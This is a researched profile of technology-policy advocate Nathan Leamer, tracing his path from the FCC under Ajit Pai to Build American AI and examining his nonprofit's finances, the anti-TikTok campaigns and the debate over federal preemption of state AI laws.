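# Nathan Leamer: career from the Federal Communications Commission to Build American AI

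## Who is Nathan Leamer, and what led to the FCC?

Nathan Leamer is an American technology-policy advocate. In 2025 he became executive director of Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a single set of federal AI rules in place of state laws. Earlier, he worked for a Michigan politician, an advocacy group and a think tank, then spent two and a half years at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, broadband, broadcasting and radio spectrum.

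His posts run in this order. Several of the dates are uncertain.

- Year unknown: undergraduate degree, Calvin College, Michigan
- About 2009 to 2010 (an inference): legislative assistant, Michigan House of Representatives
- From about January 2011 (an inference; end date unknown): legislative aide to US Representative Justin Amash
- Before spring 2015 (exact dates unknown): Generation Opportunity, an advocacy group
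- By April 2015 (start month uncertain) to early 2017: R Street Institute, a think tank, as outreach manager and eventually senior fellow
- March 2017 to September 2019 (exact days uncertain): policy adviser to FCC Chairman Ajit Pai
- After the FCC (dates uncertain): vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm
- From June of an unknown year: founder of Fixed Gear Strategies, a small consulting firm
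- Early 2020s (dates uncertain): director of the Digital First Project, a technology-policy advocacy project
- 2025: executive director, Build American AI

### The FCC, preemption and two kinds of political organisation

Congress created the FCC in 1934. Five commissioners lead it. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president chooses one of the five as chairman, and the chairman decides what comes to a vote. Much of the agency's work is writing rules. It publishes a proposal, takes comments from companies and the public, and votes on a final order. It also auctions licences to use radio frequencies and oversees the subsidies that support phone and internet service in rural areas.

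Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The doctrine rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which ranks federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by passing a statute that says states may not regulate something. Courts can also strike down a state rule because it conflicts with a federal one, or because Congress meant to leave the whole subject to federal law. An agency such as the FCC can preempt state rules too, but only within the powers Congress has given it, and companies and states often go to court over the limits of those powers.

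Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit, and its affiliate Leading the Future is a super PAC network. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main business, and it generally need not name its donors publicly. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Political operations often pair the two, which can make donors harder to identify. When a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit but usually not the people who funded it.

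### From the Michigan House to R Street

Leamer describes his early years in NATE's *Nathan Leamer*, a short profile on the site of a trade association for companies that build and maintain communications towers. After graduating from Calvin College, he took a staff job in the Michigan legislature, and he moved to Washington when the legislator he worked for won a seat in Congress. The profile does not name the legislator, but the FCC's later announcement of Leamer's appointment, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *FCC Chairman Ajit Pai Announces Staff Appointments*, lists posts as a legislative assistant in the Michigan House and as a legislative aide to Amash. Amash entered the Michigan House in 2009 and won election to Congress in November 2010, so Leamer probably moved to Washington around January 2011.

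Amash was then a Republican with strong libertarian views and one of the party's best-known critics of government surveillance. In July 2013 the House rejected, by 217 to 205, an Amash amendment to stop the National Security Agency (NSA) from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. It is unclear whether Leamer still worked for Amash by then, since the NATE profile says only that he left "after several years". Surveillance became Leamer's main public subject soon afterwards.

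Leamer then worked at Generation Opportunity, which the FCC announcement calls a millennial advocacy organisation. His profile lists a "grassroots advocacy organization" at this point in his career, evidently the same one, and describes his work there as a campaign to make it easier for craft breweries to bring their beer to market. The campaign was deregulatory but unrelated to telecoms.

Leamer then joined the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Its president, Eli Lehrer, co-founded it in 2012 after running the Heartland Institute's Washington office, according to *R Street's 2025 Real Solutions Summit*. Leamer managed R Street's dealings with Congress and federal agencies and, according to the NATE profile, helped build its technology programme.

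The first dated evidence of this job is a Capitol Hill briefing that Leamer moderated in spring 2015. The R Street Institute's *Conservative case for surveillance reform Hill briefing* records that the event set out to make a conservative argument for reform. Several sections of the Patriot Act, including the one that the NSA relied on for its phone-records programme, were then six weeks from expiring. The panellists came from R Street, the activist group FreedomWorks, the libertarian Cato Institute and Golden Frog, an internet privacy company. Part of the argument was that a strong economy depends on privacy and individual liberty. The sections lapsed on 1 June 2015, so the briefing took place around the middle of April, and Leamer must have joined R Street by then.

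Congress responded to the expiry with the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, where the government could seek them with a court's approval. Moments after the Senate passed it on 2 June, Leamer defended it on a conservative talk-radio programme, explaining what the law did and why it would not hamper intelligence agencies in pursuing terrorists, according to R Street's R.J. Lehmann (2015) in *Leamer talks USA Freedom on Lars Larson Show*. The following February he discussed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, on a podcast hosted by Evan Swarztrauber of TechFreedom, another free-market technology group. Lehmann (2016) posted the podcast on R Street's site in *Leamer talks FISA Section 702*. Swarztrauber took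 over Leamer's job at the FCC three and a half years later.

Leamer's position is clearest on the Email Privacy Act. A 1986 law let investigators obtain many older emails without a warrant. The bill would have required one, and it had 315 House cosponsors when the Judiciary Committee took it up in April 2016. The committee's chairman, Bob Goodlatte, offered an amended version. R Street Institute's *R Street urges House Judiciary Committee to pass Email Privacy Act* (2016) gives Leamer's reasons for accepting it. R Street regretted that the amended bill no longer required law enforcement to tell users directly when it sought their data. In exchange, the amendment applied the warrant rule to every law-enforcement body, including the civil agencies the original bill had exempted. Leamer called the result balanced and bipartisan, and urged the committee to send it to the floor. The House passed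 the bill unanimously two weeks later, and a statement from the R Street Institute (2016) in Leamer's name urged the Senate to do the same, but the Senate never passed it.

According to the FCC's announcement, Leamer wrote extensively at R Street about emerging technology, innovation policy and public safety. A later biography, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Nathan Leamer*, lists his subjects as emerging technology, intellectual property and privacy. The statements and appearances described above best support the mention of privacy, since they deal with what the government may do with people's data and hardly at all with broadband or spectrum. Leamer joined the FCC as a technology-policy generalist who knew Congress and could assemble a coalition, and he gained telecoms experience afterwards.

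### Policy adviser to the chairman

President Obama appointed Ajit Pai as an FCC commissioner, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously in May 2012. President Trump made him chairman in January 2017. According to Pai's official biography, in a hearing file of the U.S. House of Representatives (2017), he believed that consumers gain most "from competition, not preemptive regulation". "Preemptive" here means acting before any harm has appeared, not overriding state law.

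The chairman's office announced Leamer's appointment on Tuesday 7 March 2017, according to the FCC's list of Pai's releases, and the law firm Orrick (2017) reported it three days later. Leamer probably started on Monday 6 March, because the announcement describes Leamer as already serving and an earlier, undated notice from the R Street Institute said that Leamer would start "on Monday".

Trade-press reports of Leamer's appointment contain two errors. RBR's *Pai Welcomes New Policy Advisor, Staff Assistant* wrongly calls Amash a Democrat. John Eggerton's *FCC Chairman Ajit Pai Names New Staffers* misspells Leamer's name as "Learner", as does some coverage of his departure in 2019, so searching only for the correct spelling will miss some reports.

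A policy adviser's authority comes entirely from the chairman, who can hire advisers without anyone's consent. Advisers have no vote, unlike the five commissioners, whom the Senate confirms for fixed terms. Legal advisers are staff too, but each usually covers a defined subject, such as wireless or media. They review draft orders, meet with the companies and groups that have a stake in them, and advise on how to vote. Nicholas Degani, whom Pai named senior counsel in January 2017, had spent four years as Pai's legal adviser on wireline matters and had earlier been a counsel to the House committee that oversees the FCC, according to TV Technology's *Pai Names Team*. Not every subject specialist was a lawyer. An early staff list in TVNewsCheck includes Schwarz, an economist who had worked on universal service and spectrum policy inside the agency.

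Leamer's appointment notice didn't assign a subject area. The best evidence of what the job involved is TheBridge's *Nathan Leamer*, a questionnaire on a networking site for people in technology and politics. Its heading gives Leamer's next employer, but Leamer mentions work "here at the FCC" in the answers, so they date from the time in Pai's office. Leamer wrote that experience running coalitions at R Street was useful in the new job, and that the chairman's office tried to keep communicating with consumer groups, industry and other interested parties. This sounds like outreach, with Leamer explaining the chairman's plans to people outside the agency and bringing their views back. The choice of Swarztrauber as successor also suggests this. Swarztrauber had run public affairs at TechFreedom, and Commissioner Brendan Carr, his previous boss at the FCC, praised his knack for explaining technical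 issues and winning support for them.

### What the agency did, and Leamer's part in it

The Pai FCC's best-known decision was the repeal of net neutrality rules. In 2015 the commission had classified broadband as a telecommunications service, legally similar to telephone service, and barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or charging websites for faster delivery. Pai proposed undoing this in spring 2017, and the commission approved the repeal on 14 December. The order also tried to stop states from writing their own net neutrality rules.

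The commission also worked on 5G, the generation of mobile networks then arriving. These networks need more spectrum and many more small antennas on poles and buildings. In August 2018 the commission made it easier for companies to attach equipment to utility poles. The next month it limited the fees and delays that cities could impose on small antennas, and Pai published an overall strategy called the 5G FAST Plan. The country's first auction of 5G spectrum ended in January 2019.

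The third was Chinese equipment and carriers. In April 2018 the commission proposed to keep federal subsidies from going to suppliers it judged a threat to national security, mainly targeting Huawei and ZTE. In May 2019 it refused China Mobile permission to offer telecom services in the United States. It passed the subsidy ban in November 2019, after Leamer had left. The FCC's list of releases also includes a forum on AI and machine learning in November 2018, among many smaller items that are mostly about robocalls, rural broadband and hurricane damage.

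No account of Leamer's time at the agency connects him to any one of these decisions. The NATE profile mentions "a host of exciting initiatives and projects" but names none. Pai came closest when Leamer left, saying that he had "played an important role in all that we’ve been able to accomplish", as quoted in Wireless Estimator's *Swarztrauber, FCC Chairman Pai’s new policy advisor, is well-versed on towers* (2019). This is routine praise for a departing employee and too general to show what he worked on. Leamer's job was outreach and the net neutrality repeal took up much of the agency's attention, so it is reasonable to suppose that he spent much of 2017 talking to people about it, but the orders themselves are the work of the commission and its bureaus.

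Leamer had left by 27 September 2019, when Wireless Estimator reported the change, and Swarztrauber started on Monday 30 September, according to Eggerton's *Swarztrauber Takes Over as Pai Policy Adviser*. The FCC announced the replacement that same day, and the Benton Institute (2019) described Leamer as having "recently left", so he probably left in September, though the exact day is unclear. Pai said Leamer had served for two and a half years, which matches the dates, though Leamer rounds this up to three in his own profile.

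## What did Leamer do after the FCC, and who paid for it?

Leamer left the FCC by the end of September 2019 and went to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm based in Arlington, Virginia. He was already a vice president there when he joined the board of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, on 21 February 2020, according to the group's *TPA Welcomes New Board Member* (2020). Over the next few years he founded his consultancy, Fixed Gear Strategies, and became executive director of the Digital First Project.

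Most of the clients and donors behind this work are unknown. More is known about where the money went, largely thanks to *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, a January 2026 investigation by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy.

### Targeted Victory and Fixed Gear Strategies

Targeted Victory sells election campaign methods to politicians, advocacy groups and companies. Built In's company profile, *Targeted Victory*, describes it as a right-of-center firm founded in 2009 that has raised more than $1.45 billion online for its clients and managed over $330 million in digital advertising. The profile also advertises field teams that can reach any part of the country within 48 hours. Co-founder Zac Moffatt later became one of the two people running Leading the Future. According to Axios (2025), the firm also aims to help the largest American companies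 deal with the Trump administration.

Some of its clients are nonprofits, which must report their largest contractors. Siviq's *Targeted Victory LLC*, a compilation of those reports, shows nine nonprofits paying the firm about $24 million between 2018 and 2024, not counting one payment that seems to appear twice. The conservative legal group Judicial Watch paid the most, for digital advertising. Stand With Crypto, which campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry, paid $6 million in 2024.

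According to his NATE profile, Leamer was the firm's vice president of public affairs and ran its telecommunications practice. Public affairs work means trying to change what officials, journalists and voters think about an issue that matters to a client. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance described his subjects more broadly, as "tech and telecom issues". Neither description names a client. He also kept up his interest in surveillance law. The Regulatory Transparency Project lists a podcast in which he and Ashley Baker discussed whether Congress should renew expiring parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

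In the NATE profile, Leamer says Fixed Gear Strategies helps clients with "the intersection of tech policy and messaging", which is close to his work at Targeted Victory. He probably founded the firm in June 2022 or June 2023, since Transformer reports that he was still at Targeted Victory when American Resolve, the nonprofit that houses the Digital First Project, began in 2022. Fixed Gear's clients are unknown. An author biography at the libertarian magazine Reason lists his titles at Fixed Gear and Digital First side by side, so he held both posts at the same time.

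### The Digital First Project

Transformer quotes the Digital First Project as saying that it works on "closing the digital divide and advocating for market-friendly policies". The digital divide is the gap between people with good internet access and people without it. American Resolve's tax returns list three aims that fit this description: spreading broadband to all Americans, promoting innovation across the internet, and making Americans' devices, networks and platforms more secure. The third aim covers the project's campaign against TikTok.

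A good example of Leamer's broadband work is a February 2024 letter to Congress, which he signed for the Digital First Project. The 2021 infrastructure law required the FCC to prevent "digital discrimination", meaning unequal access to broadband because of income, race or similar traits. In November 2023 the commission, by then under a Democratic majority, adopted rules that covered company practices with unequal effects, even unintentional ones. Norquist, Kerpen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination Coalition Letter*, called this a "power-grab" and asked Congress to hold the agency to account. According to Law360's *Conservative Groups Fight FCC Digital Equity Rule*, two dozen right-leaning organisations backed the appeal.

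The letter's signatories argued that internet providers often do not choose where they build, because state and local governments control most of the permits. They wrote that providers, left to themselves, would try to win as many customers as possible in places without service. The point about permits is fair, but it does not apply to a company that has its permits and upgrades the richer neighbourhoods first, which was one of the main worries of the rule's supporters.

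Leamer also worked under the Digital First name outside coalitions. Transformer lists numerous op-eds, endorsements of cabinet nominees and a comment on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and notes that congressional committees and the White House quoted him. His article for Reason, "Which Way, FCC—Build or Stagnate?", contrasted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's call for Americans to build more with Washington's habit of regulating.

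### American Resolve's money

The Digital First Project calls itself a nonprofit but is not a separate legal entity. Leamer told Transformer that it is "a project within American Resolve". Stephen DeMaura set up American Resolve in 2022, while he and Leamer were both vice presidents at Targeted Victory. American Resolve's president is now Tad Rupp, a partner at Targeted Victory. Its secretary is now Jill Barclay, a former managing director at the firm who is also president of Build American AI. Leamer continued to run Digital First after he took over Build American AI, according to an earlier Transformer article, *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

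Most of what American Resolve spent in its first two years went to Targeted Victory.

| Year | Income | Spending | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |
| 2022 and 2023 together | $1,052,000 | $665,878 | $544,443 | 82% |
| 2024 | $67,500 | $253,650 | Unknown | Unknown |

The income and spending totals match the tax data in Siviq's *American Resolve Inc* and Grantable's *American Resolve Inc*. The payments to Targeted Victory are harder to check. They come from Transformer's reading of the returns, which describe the 2022 payment as "media consulting placement" and the 2023 payment as "media and field services". The 2023 expense lines in Intellispect's *American Resolve Inc* total only $195,436 and leave more than half the year's spending unlabeled, so they neither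 confirm nor contradict the $344,038. Siviq's list of the nonprofits that paid Targeted Victory omits American Resolve, but the list is evidently incomplete because it includes smaller payments than this one.

American Resolve spent $253,650 in 2024. Transformer reports $157,500, but that figure covers only advertising and promotion. The organisation spent another $96,082 on professional fees and contractors and $68 on office costs. It filed a short return that year, as small nonprofits may, and the return lists no recipients, so it is unclear whether Targeted Victory again received most of the money, or any of it.

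American Resolve took in about $1.12 million over the three years, and the public does not know who provided it. Transformer describes the 2022 income as donations from undisclosed sources. In 2023, only $325,000 came from contributions. The other $222,000 was "program service revenue", the tax agency's term for what a nonprofit earns from services connected with its mission. Some of the income was therefore probably a fee for work done, and knowing who the customer was would make it much clearer whose interests the work served. Income fell by 88 per cent in 2024, and American Resolve covered most of that year's spending from savings.

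It is also unclear who, if anyone, paid Leamer to run Digital First. American Resolve reported no payroll in 2022 or 2023, its 2024 spending leaves no room for one, and its 2023 and 2024 returns do not list Leamer as an officer. After Targeted Victory's share and the legal and accounting bills, about $50,600 was left in 2023 for everyone else. Leamer could have received some of that as a contractor, drawn a salary from Targeted Victory, or worked without pay.

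Political nonprofits often have no staff and hire consultants for nearly everything, and many advocacy projects share a parent organisation's legal status. American Resolve is less usual because people from one consulting firm ran it while it paid that firm. Transformer concludes that Digital First "appears to be a channel for funding" Targeted Victory's activities. That is a fair description of the spending in 2022 and 2023, but the returns do not show whether the firm gave good value or whether its other clients influenced what Digital First argued. On its 2024 return, which Rupp signed, American Resolve answered no when asked whether it had given insiders more than fair value, but outsiders cannot check that answer without seeing the contracts.

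American Resolve also gave $20,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance in 2022. Leamer had been on the Alliance's board for two years by then, and DeMaura had been one of its officers since 2014. Intellispect also lists a grant of the same size to the 60 Plus Association and describes both as general support. Transformer calls the Alliance grant a potential conflict of interest. The conflict is clearer for DeMaura, who led the organisation giving the money and was an officer of the one receiving it. Nothing in the returns suggests that Leamer chose the recipient. He declined to comment and referred Transformer to the two organisations. The Alliance said it does not discuss grants, and DeMaura, Rupp and Targeted Victory did not reply.

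The similarly named American Resolve Policy Fund is a separately registered organisation with no known link to Leamer. It has promoted the Republican politician Kristi Noem and paid her company, according to CREW's *Kristi Noem’s company was paid almost $140,000 by a pro-Noem group*.

### The campaigns against TikTok

In March 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was paying the consulting firm Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok. The story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok*, drew on the firm's internal emails. In one from that February, a director wrote that people needed to hear that TikTok was "the real threat", while Meta was only "the current punching bag". Another employee wanted to suggest that state attorneys general and members of Congress were focusing on the wrong bills,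 while Meta faced privacy and antitrust complaints.

The firm hired dozens of public relations companies around the country, helped to place opinion pieces and letters in regional papers, and circulated a document called "Bad TikTok Clips" that collected stories about dangerous teenage trends. These included the "devious licks" challenge, in which students vandalised their schools, and a supposed challenge to slap a teacher. The Post reported that rumours of both had begun on Facebook and that the slapping challenge never existed on TikTok. The emails also show that the firm sought persuasive local signatories. The chair of a Democratic group in Iowa signed a letter to the Des Moines Register, and employees wrote that her position would carry weight with legislators, according to the Free Speech Project's *Facebook hires GOP consulting firm in DC area to smear rival TikTok* (2022).

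Targeted Victory would not answer the Post's questions, saying only that it had represented Meta for several years and was proud of the work. After publication, Moffatt wrote on Twitter that the story's key points were false and that it mischaracterised the firm. He denied that someone else had worded the letters or that their authors were unaware of Meta's involvement. He may be right about both, but neither point answers the Post's other complaint, that the published letters did not tell readers about the Meta-funded firm behind them. Moffatt did not deny that Meta was a client.

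In early 2023, the Digital First Project ran advertisements against TikTok. According to Transformer, the ads discussed the "risks TikTok poses to the United States" and included the claim that "TikTok admits to spying on U.S. users." This probably refers to a December 2022 admission by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that employees had improperly obtained the data of several users, including journalists. The claim had a factual basis, but its wording makes a specific breach sound like a general practice.

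Transformer presents the two campaigns side by side. The connection is suggestive because the firm Meta had hired to campaign against TikTok received most of American Resolve's money in the year that American Resolve's project attacked TikTok. However, none of the reports establishes that Meta paid for the 2023 advertisements or that Leamer worked on Meta's account, and the Post's story does not mention Leamer. It is also unclear whether Meta was still paying for an anti-TikTok campaign by 2023, or whether Targeted Victory made or placed Digital First's advertisements.

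Leamer also had his own reasons to oppose TikTok. The FCC had acted against Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile while he worked for Pai, and Commissioner Brendan Carr had asked Apple and Google to remove TikTok from their app stores in June 2022. By early 2023, hostility to TikTok was common in both parties. A donor list for American Resolve could settle whether Meta was involved, but Leamer did not provide one when Transformer asked who had funded Digital First, American Resolve and Build American AI.

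### Leamer's reply

When Transformer asked Leamer for comment, he said that its editor and staff "are funded by and have worked for" organisations including Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center, and that these were on an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. Open Philanthropy makes grants and has funded work on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer. Leamer added that such groups were trying to stop a bipartisan regulatory framework that would create jobs, help the United States compete with China and protect children.

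Transformer printed the statement with a link to a full list of its own donors and the Tarbell Center's. Leamer's point about funding matters because a publication whose backers worry about AI has a reason to look hard at the head of an industry campaign, which may have affected which nonprofit it investigated and how it described its findings. But the statement does not dispute any of those findings. The spending figures come from American Resolve's own tax returns, and Leamer himself confirmed that Digital First is a project inside American Resolve. Transformer's one clear error, on the 2024 total, understated American Resolve's spending.

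## How did a telecom specialist come to AI policy?

Leamer's earliest known writing on AI is one paragraph in *Two Contrasting Approaches to Policy* (2024), an essay about broadband. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, published the essay in its journal in autumn 2024. Leamer cited congressional testimony from 19 September, so he finished it after that date. He may have written about AI before, since the FCC credited him in 2017 with extensive work on emerging technology.

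The paragraph concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against extreme risks. Leamer wrote that legislators had tried to "strangle open source AI in the cradle" and that their rules would drive leading AI companies out of the state. Open-source developers let anyone download and alter their models, and critics of the bill feared that these developers would stop if the law held them responsible for what others did with the models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody could test Leamer's prediction. Leamer did not ask for a federal law in its place.

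The rest of the essay is about the FCC, and Leamer soon republished it, almost word for word, in Reason as *Which Way, FCC*. That version calls Brendan Carr the newly appointed chairman and Jessica Rosenworcel the current one, so it dates from after Trump chose Carr in mid-November 2024 and before the inauguration in January 2025.

In both versions, Leamer divides regulators into two camps. One takes a "Mother, may I?" approach, restricting companies in advance to prevent harms he considers hypothetical, while the other uses a light touch and lets companies build. He puts the Democratic chairs Rosenworcel and Tom Wheeler in the first camp, and Carr and Leamer's former boss Pai in the second. His examples are net neutrality, the digital discrimination rules and a $42 billion federal broadband programme that, he wrote, had spent nothing on connecting anyone three years after Congress authorised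 it.

His evidence for light-touch regulation is thin. He pointed out that American networks handled the surge of pandemic traffic better than European ones, and that internet speeds rose immediately after Pai repealed the net neutrality rules. But networks take years to plan and build, so an immediate rise probably came more from investments companies had made under the old rules. Europe also differs from the United States in many ways besides net neutrality.

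Nearly all the regulation Leamer attacked in these essays was federal, but he objected to rules written in advance by any level of government. A single national rulebook would satisfy that objection only if it were light.

### The comment on the AI Action Plan

Leamer's next writing on AI was about hardware. In early February 2025, as Vice President JD Vance headed to an AI summit in Paris, Leamer published an op-ed in the Washington Examiner titled *America must lead in AI innovation to counter China*. The Chinese startup DeepSeek had just released models that matched those of leading American companies, reportedly with far less computing power. Leamer argued that American developers had invested so heavily in Nvidia's chips and software that trying anything else had become too expensive, while DeepSeek had been free to experiment. But he also wrote that DeepSeek was reportedly using Nvidia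 hardware in an unusual way, which suggests that a company could depend on Nvidia's chips and still innovate.

He developed these ideas in a submission to the Trump administration, which was asking the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. He wrote the submission, *Comment to the Record on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (Leamer, 2025), on behalf of the Digital First Project and dated it 14 March, the day before the consultation closed. NITRD, the federal research office that helped run the consultation, posted 10,068 responses.

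Leamer first asked for more domestic chip production and more data centres. He wrote that one company supplied over 90 per cent of the advanced AI chips in American data centres, citing an article about Nvidia. He wanted the country to plan for supply disruptions and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. His telecom precedent was "the reliance on Chinese telecom infrastructure". Some American carriers had installed Huawei and ZTE equipment before Washington decided that it was a security threat, and replacing it was expensive. Leamer concluded that the country should act before a dependence forms. The comparison is loose, though, because Nvidia is American. The fear about Huawei was that the Chinese government could exploit its equipment, whereas dependence on Nvidia mainly exposes buyers to shortages and high prices.

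His second request, for open standards and several competing suppliers, draws more directly on telecoms. Mobile operators have usually bought the main parts of their radio networks from one manufacturer, because different companies' equipment did not work well together. Open interfaces, which are published specifications for how the parts connect, let an operator mix suppliers and replace one without rebuilding everything. Leamer cited secure 5G networks as evidence that this encourages innovation and makes customers less dependent on a single supplier. In AI, he wanted open hardware and software standards, and programming tools that work with any manufacturer's chips.

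Leamer wanted the federal government, which spends more than $92 billion a year on information technology, to use its AI purchases to promote open standards. He also proposed test sites inside federal agencies where small companies could try out their products. He complained of exclusive arrangements that bypass open standards, citing an article about a networking partnership between Cisco and Nvidia. He again used 5G as the model, and the FCC's plan to keep subsidies from Huawei and ZTE had rested on the same idea. This request fits awkwardly with his essays, which had criticised the Biden administration for attaching conditions to broadband money and called for technology-neutral funding. A government may reasonably be choosier about what it buys for itself than about what it subsidises, but Leamer was still asking officials to favour one way of designing technology over another.

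The last group of proposals dealt with China. Leamer asked for domestic alternatives to foreign AI hardware and software, stronger defences against cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (tampering with a model, for example through its training data), and enough competition to avoid reliance on one design. He cited DeepSeek to show the urgency, and his source for its achievements was his own Washington Examiner op-ed.

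Much of the comment would have helped Nvidia's competitors. There is no evidence that any of them paid for it, but the Digital First Project does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

He later drew another lesson from telecoms. In *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, an op-ed published in The Daily Wire around May 2026, he attacked a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic was using real dangers from China to justify safety rules that would protect its own position. He accepted export controls on chips but thought them insufficient. He argued that experience in telecoms showed "they alone cannot make the world dependent on American technology", and that most businesses would choose a cheap Chinese model that was good enough over an expensive American one that was slightly better. In 2025 he had warned Americans against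 depending on one company's technology, and now he wanted the rest of the world to adopt American technology as its standard. The two positions are compatible if the aim is national advantage, but the second, unlike the first, is not an argument for open competition in itself.

### From hardware to state laws

The March 2025 comment does not mention state AI laws, and it uses the word "preempt" only once, about foreign threats. State AI legislation was already a known issue, since OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI bills in its response to the same consultation. The administration's final plan endorsed a limited form of preemption, which Leamer had not requested.

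In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a much larger bill, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Leamer took over Build American AI that year, and by December he was making the full case for a single national standard. None of his four pieces from autumn 2024 to March 2025 had made that case, so he probably adopted the argument between March and December. Both the debate in Congress and the new job could explain the change.

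The December statement appeared in Semafor, days after House Republicans failed to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill. Leamer said that about 1,200 AI proposals and laws were emerging across the 50 states. He warned that companies would face "50 different interpretations of AI governance", which startups would find almost impossible to follow. He said innovation and hiring would slow, and China would take the lead in setting global standards. He wanted Congress to pass a single national framework.

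In May 2026 Leamer explicitly compared AI to telecoms, arguing that AI, like the internet, crosses state lines and so needs national rules.

The figure of 1,200 combines laws with proposals, most of which never pass. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 state laws directly about AI in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Many of the other laws only set up study groups or research programmes. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with extensive duties for developers. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, which covers laws from 2023 to 2025, concludes that the states were moving towards agreement and suggests that their laws could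 serve as a template for a federal one.

Colorado is still a good example for Leamer's side. Its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the law and then asked Congress to override state AI laws like it, as Thierer noted in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, published by Leamer's former employer, R Street. Polis said the law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". In August 2025, Colorado's legislature voted to delay the law until June 2026. Even bills that never pass can put some burden on a small company, because it has to plan products before it knows which bills will fail.

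The internet and AI cross state lines, as do trucks and packaged food. Congress may regulate all of them because the Constitution gives it power over commerce between states. Whether it should also stop the states from regulating them is a separate question. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest asking whether the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. By that test, Leamer has a strong case on the development of large AI models, which cost a great deal to build, cost little to serve to each extra customer, and are much the same everywhere. His case is weaker for uses of AI in mortgage lending, policing or schools, which states have long regulated.

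Semafor printed Leamer's proposal alongside a competing one from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. Lummis also wanted a national standard, but as a minimum that states could exceed. She called a moratorium on state laws a mistake and gave the example of Tennessee, which protects its singers and songwriters from imitations of their voices and likenesses. She said AI might one day detect such fakes reliably, but until then Congress should respect what states do to protect their artists. Leamer's objection to 50 sets of rules applies to this plan too, because a federal minimum still lets states add different requirements, some of which Lummis considers worth having.

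States can also try out different rules and compare the results before Congress settles on one, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. This argument is strongest where nobody yet knows which rules work, which is true of much of AI. It is weaker when companies find it simpler to follow one large state's rule everywhere, which makes it the national rule in practice.

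### When the FCC tried to override the states

Telecom regulation has its own recent history of preemption, which began while Leamer worked for Pai. When the FCC repealed net neutrality in December 2017, it claimed to override "any state or local requirements that are inconsistent with the federal deregulatory approach", including any that would bring back the repealed rules, according to *ACA Connects v. Bonta*, a later federal appeals court ruling (Schroeder and Wallace, 2022).

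States and consumer groups sued. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the case on 1 October 2019, within weeks of Leamer's departure from the agency. It upheld the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules because the FCC had not shown that it had legal authority to impose it, according to the case summary in Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). States could again restrict blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes, according to Inside Global Tech's *Federal Appellate Court Largely Upholds FCC's Order Repealing Most Net Neutrality Rules* (2019).

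The reasoning was based on how the FCC had carried out the repeal. The Communications Act gives the agency broad power over "telecommunications services" and much less over "information services". By moving broadband from the first category to the second, Pai's FCC gave up its own power to impose net neutrality rules, and without that power it could not preempt state rules either. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the repeal, had similarly complained that the agency disclaimed authority over internet providers while apparently keeping the authority to stop states from stepping in.

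The ruling left open whether a particular state law might conflict with federal law, and the industry tested this in California. In 2018 the state had passed SB-822, which essentially restored the repealed rules for customers there. Four trade associations asked for an injunction, arguing that the FCC had meant to end net neutrality regulation, not to replace it with a "checkerboard of state regulations". They also argued that federal law left no room for states to regulate interstate services.

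The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both arguments on 28 January 2022. Schroeder, writing for the court, held that "only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority", so a federal preference for having no rules was not enough. She also found that provisions of the Communications Act ruled out the claim that only the federal government could regulate interstate services. The decision concerned a preliminary injunction, not the final outcome of the case, and Wallace wrote separately to warn against using such appeals to learn how a court views the whole dispute. The ruling was still binding in Washington and Oregon, which had their own net neutrality laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022).

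The internet, which Leamer cites as an example of something that needs national rules, has operated under a mixture of federal and state rules. That mixture may have been easier to comply with than a patchwork of AI laws would be, because California largely copied repealed federal rules that internet providers had already followed nationwide, while states writing AI laws have no such rules to copy.

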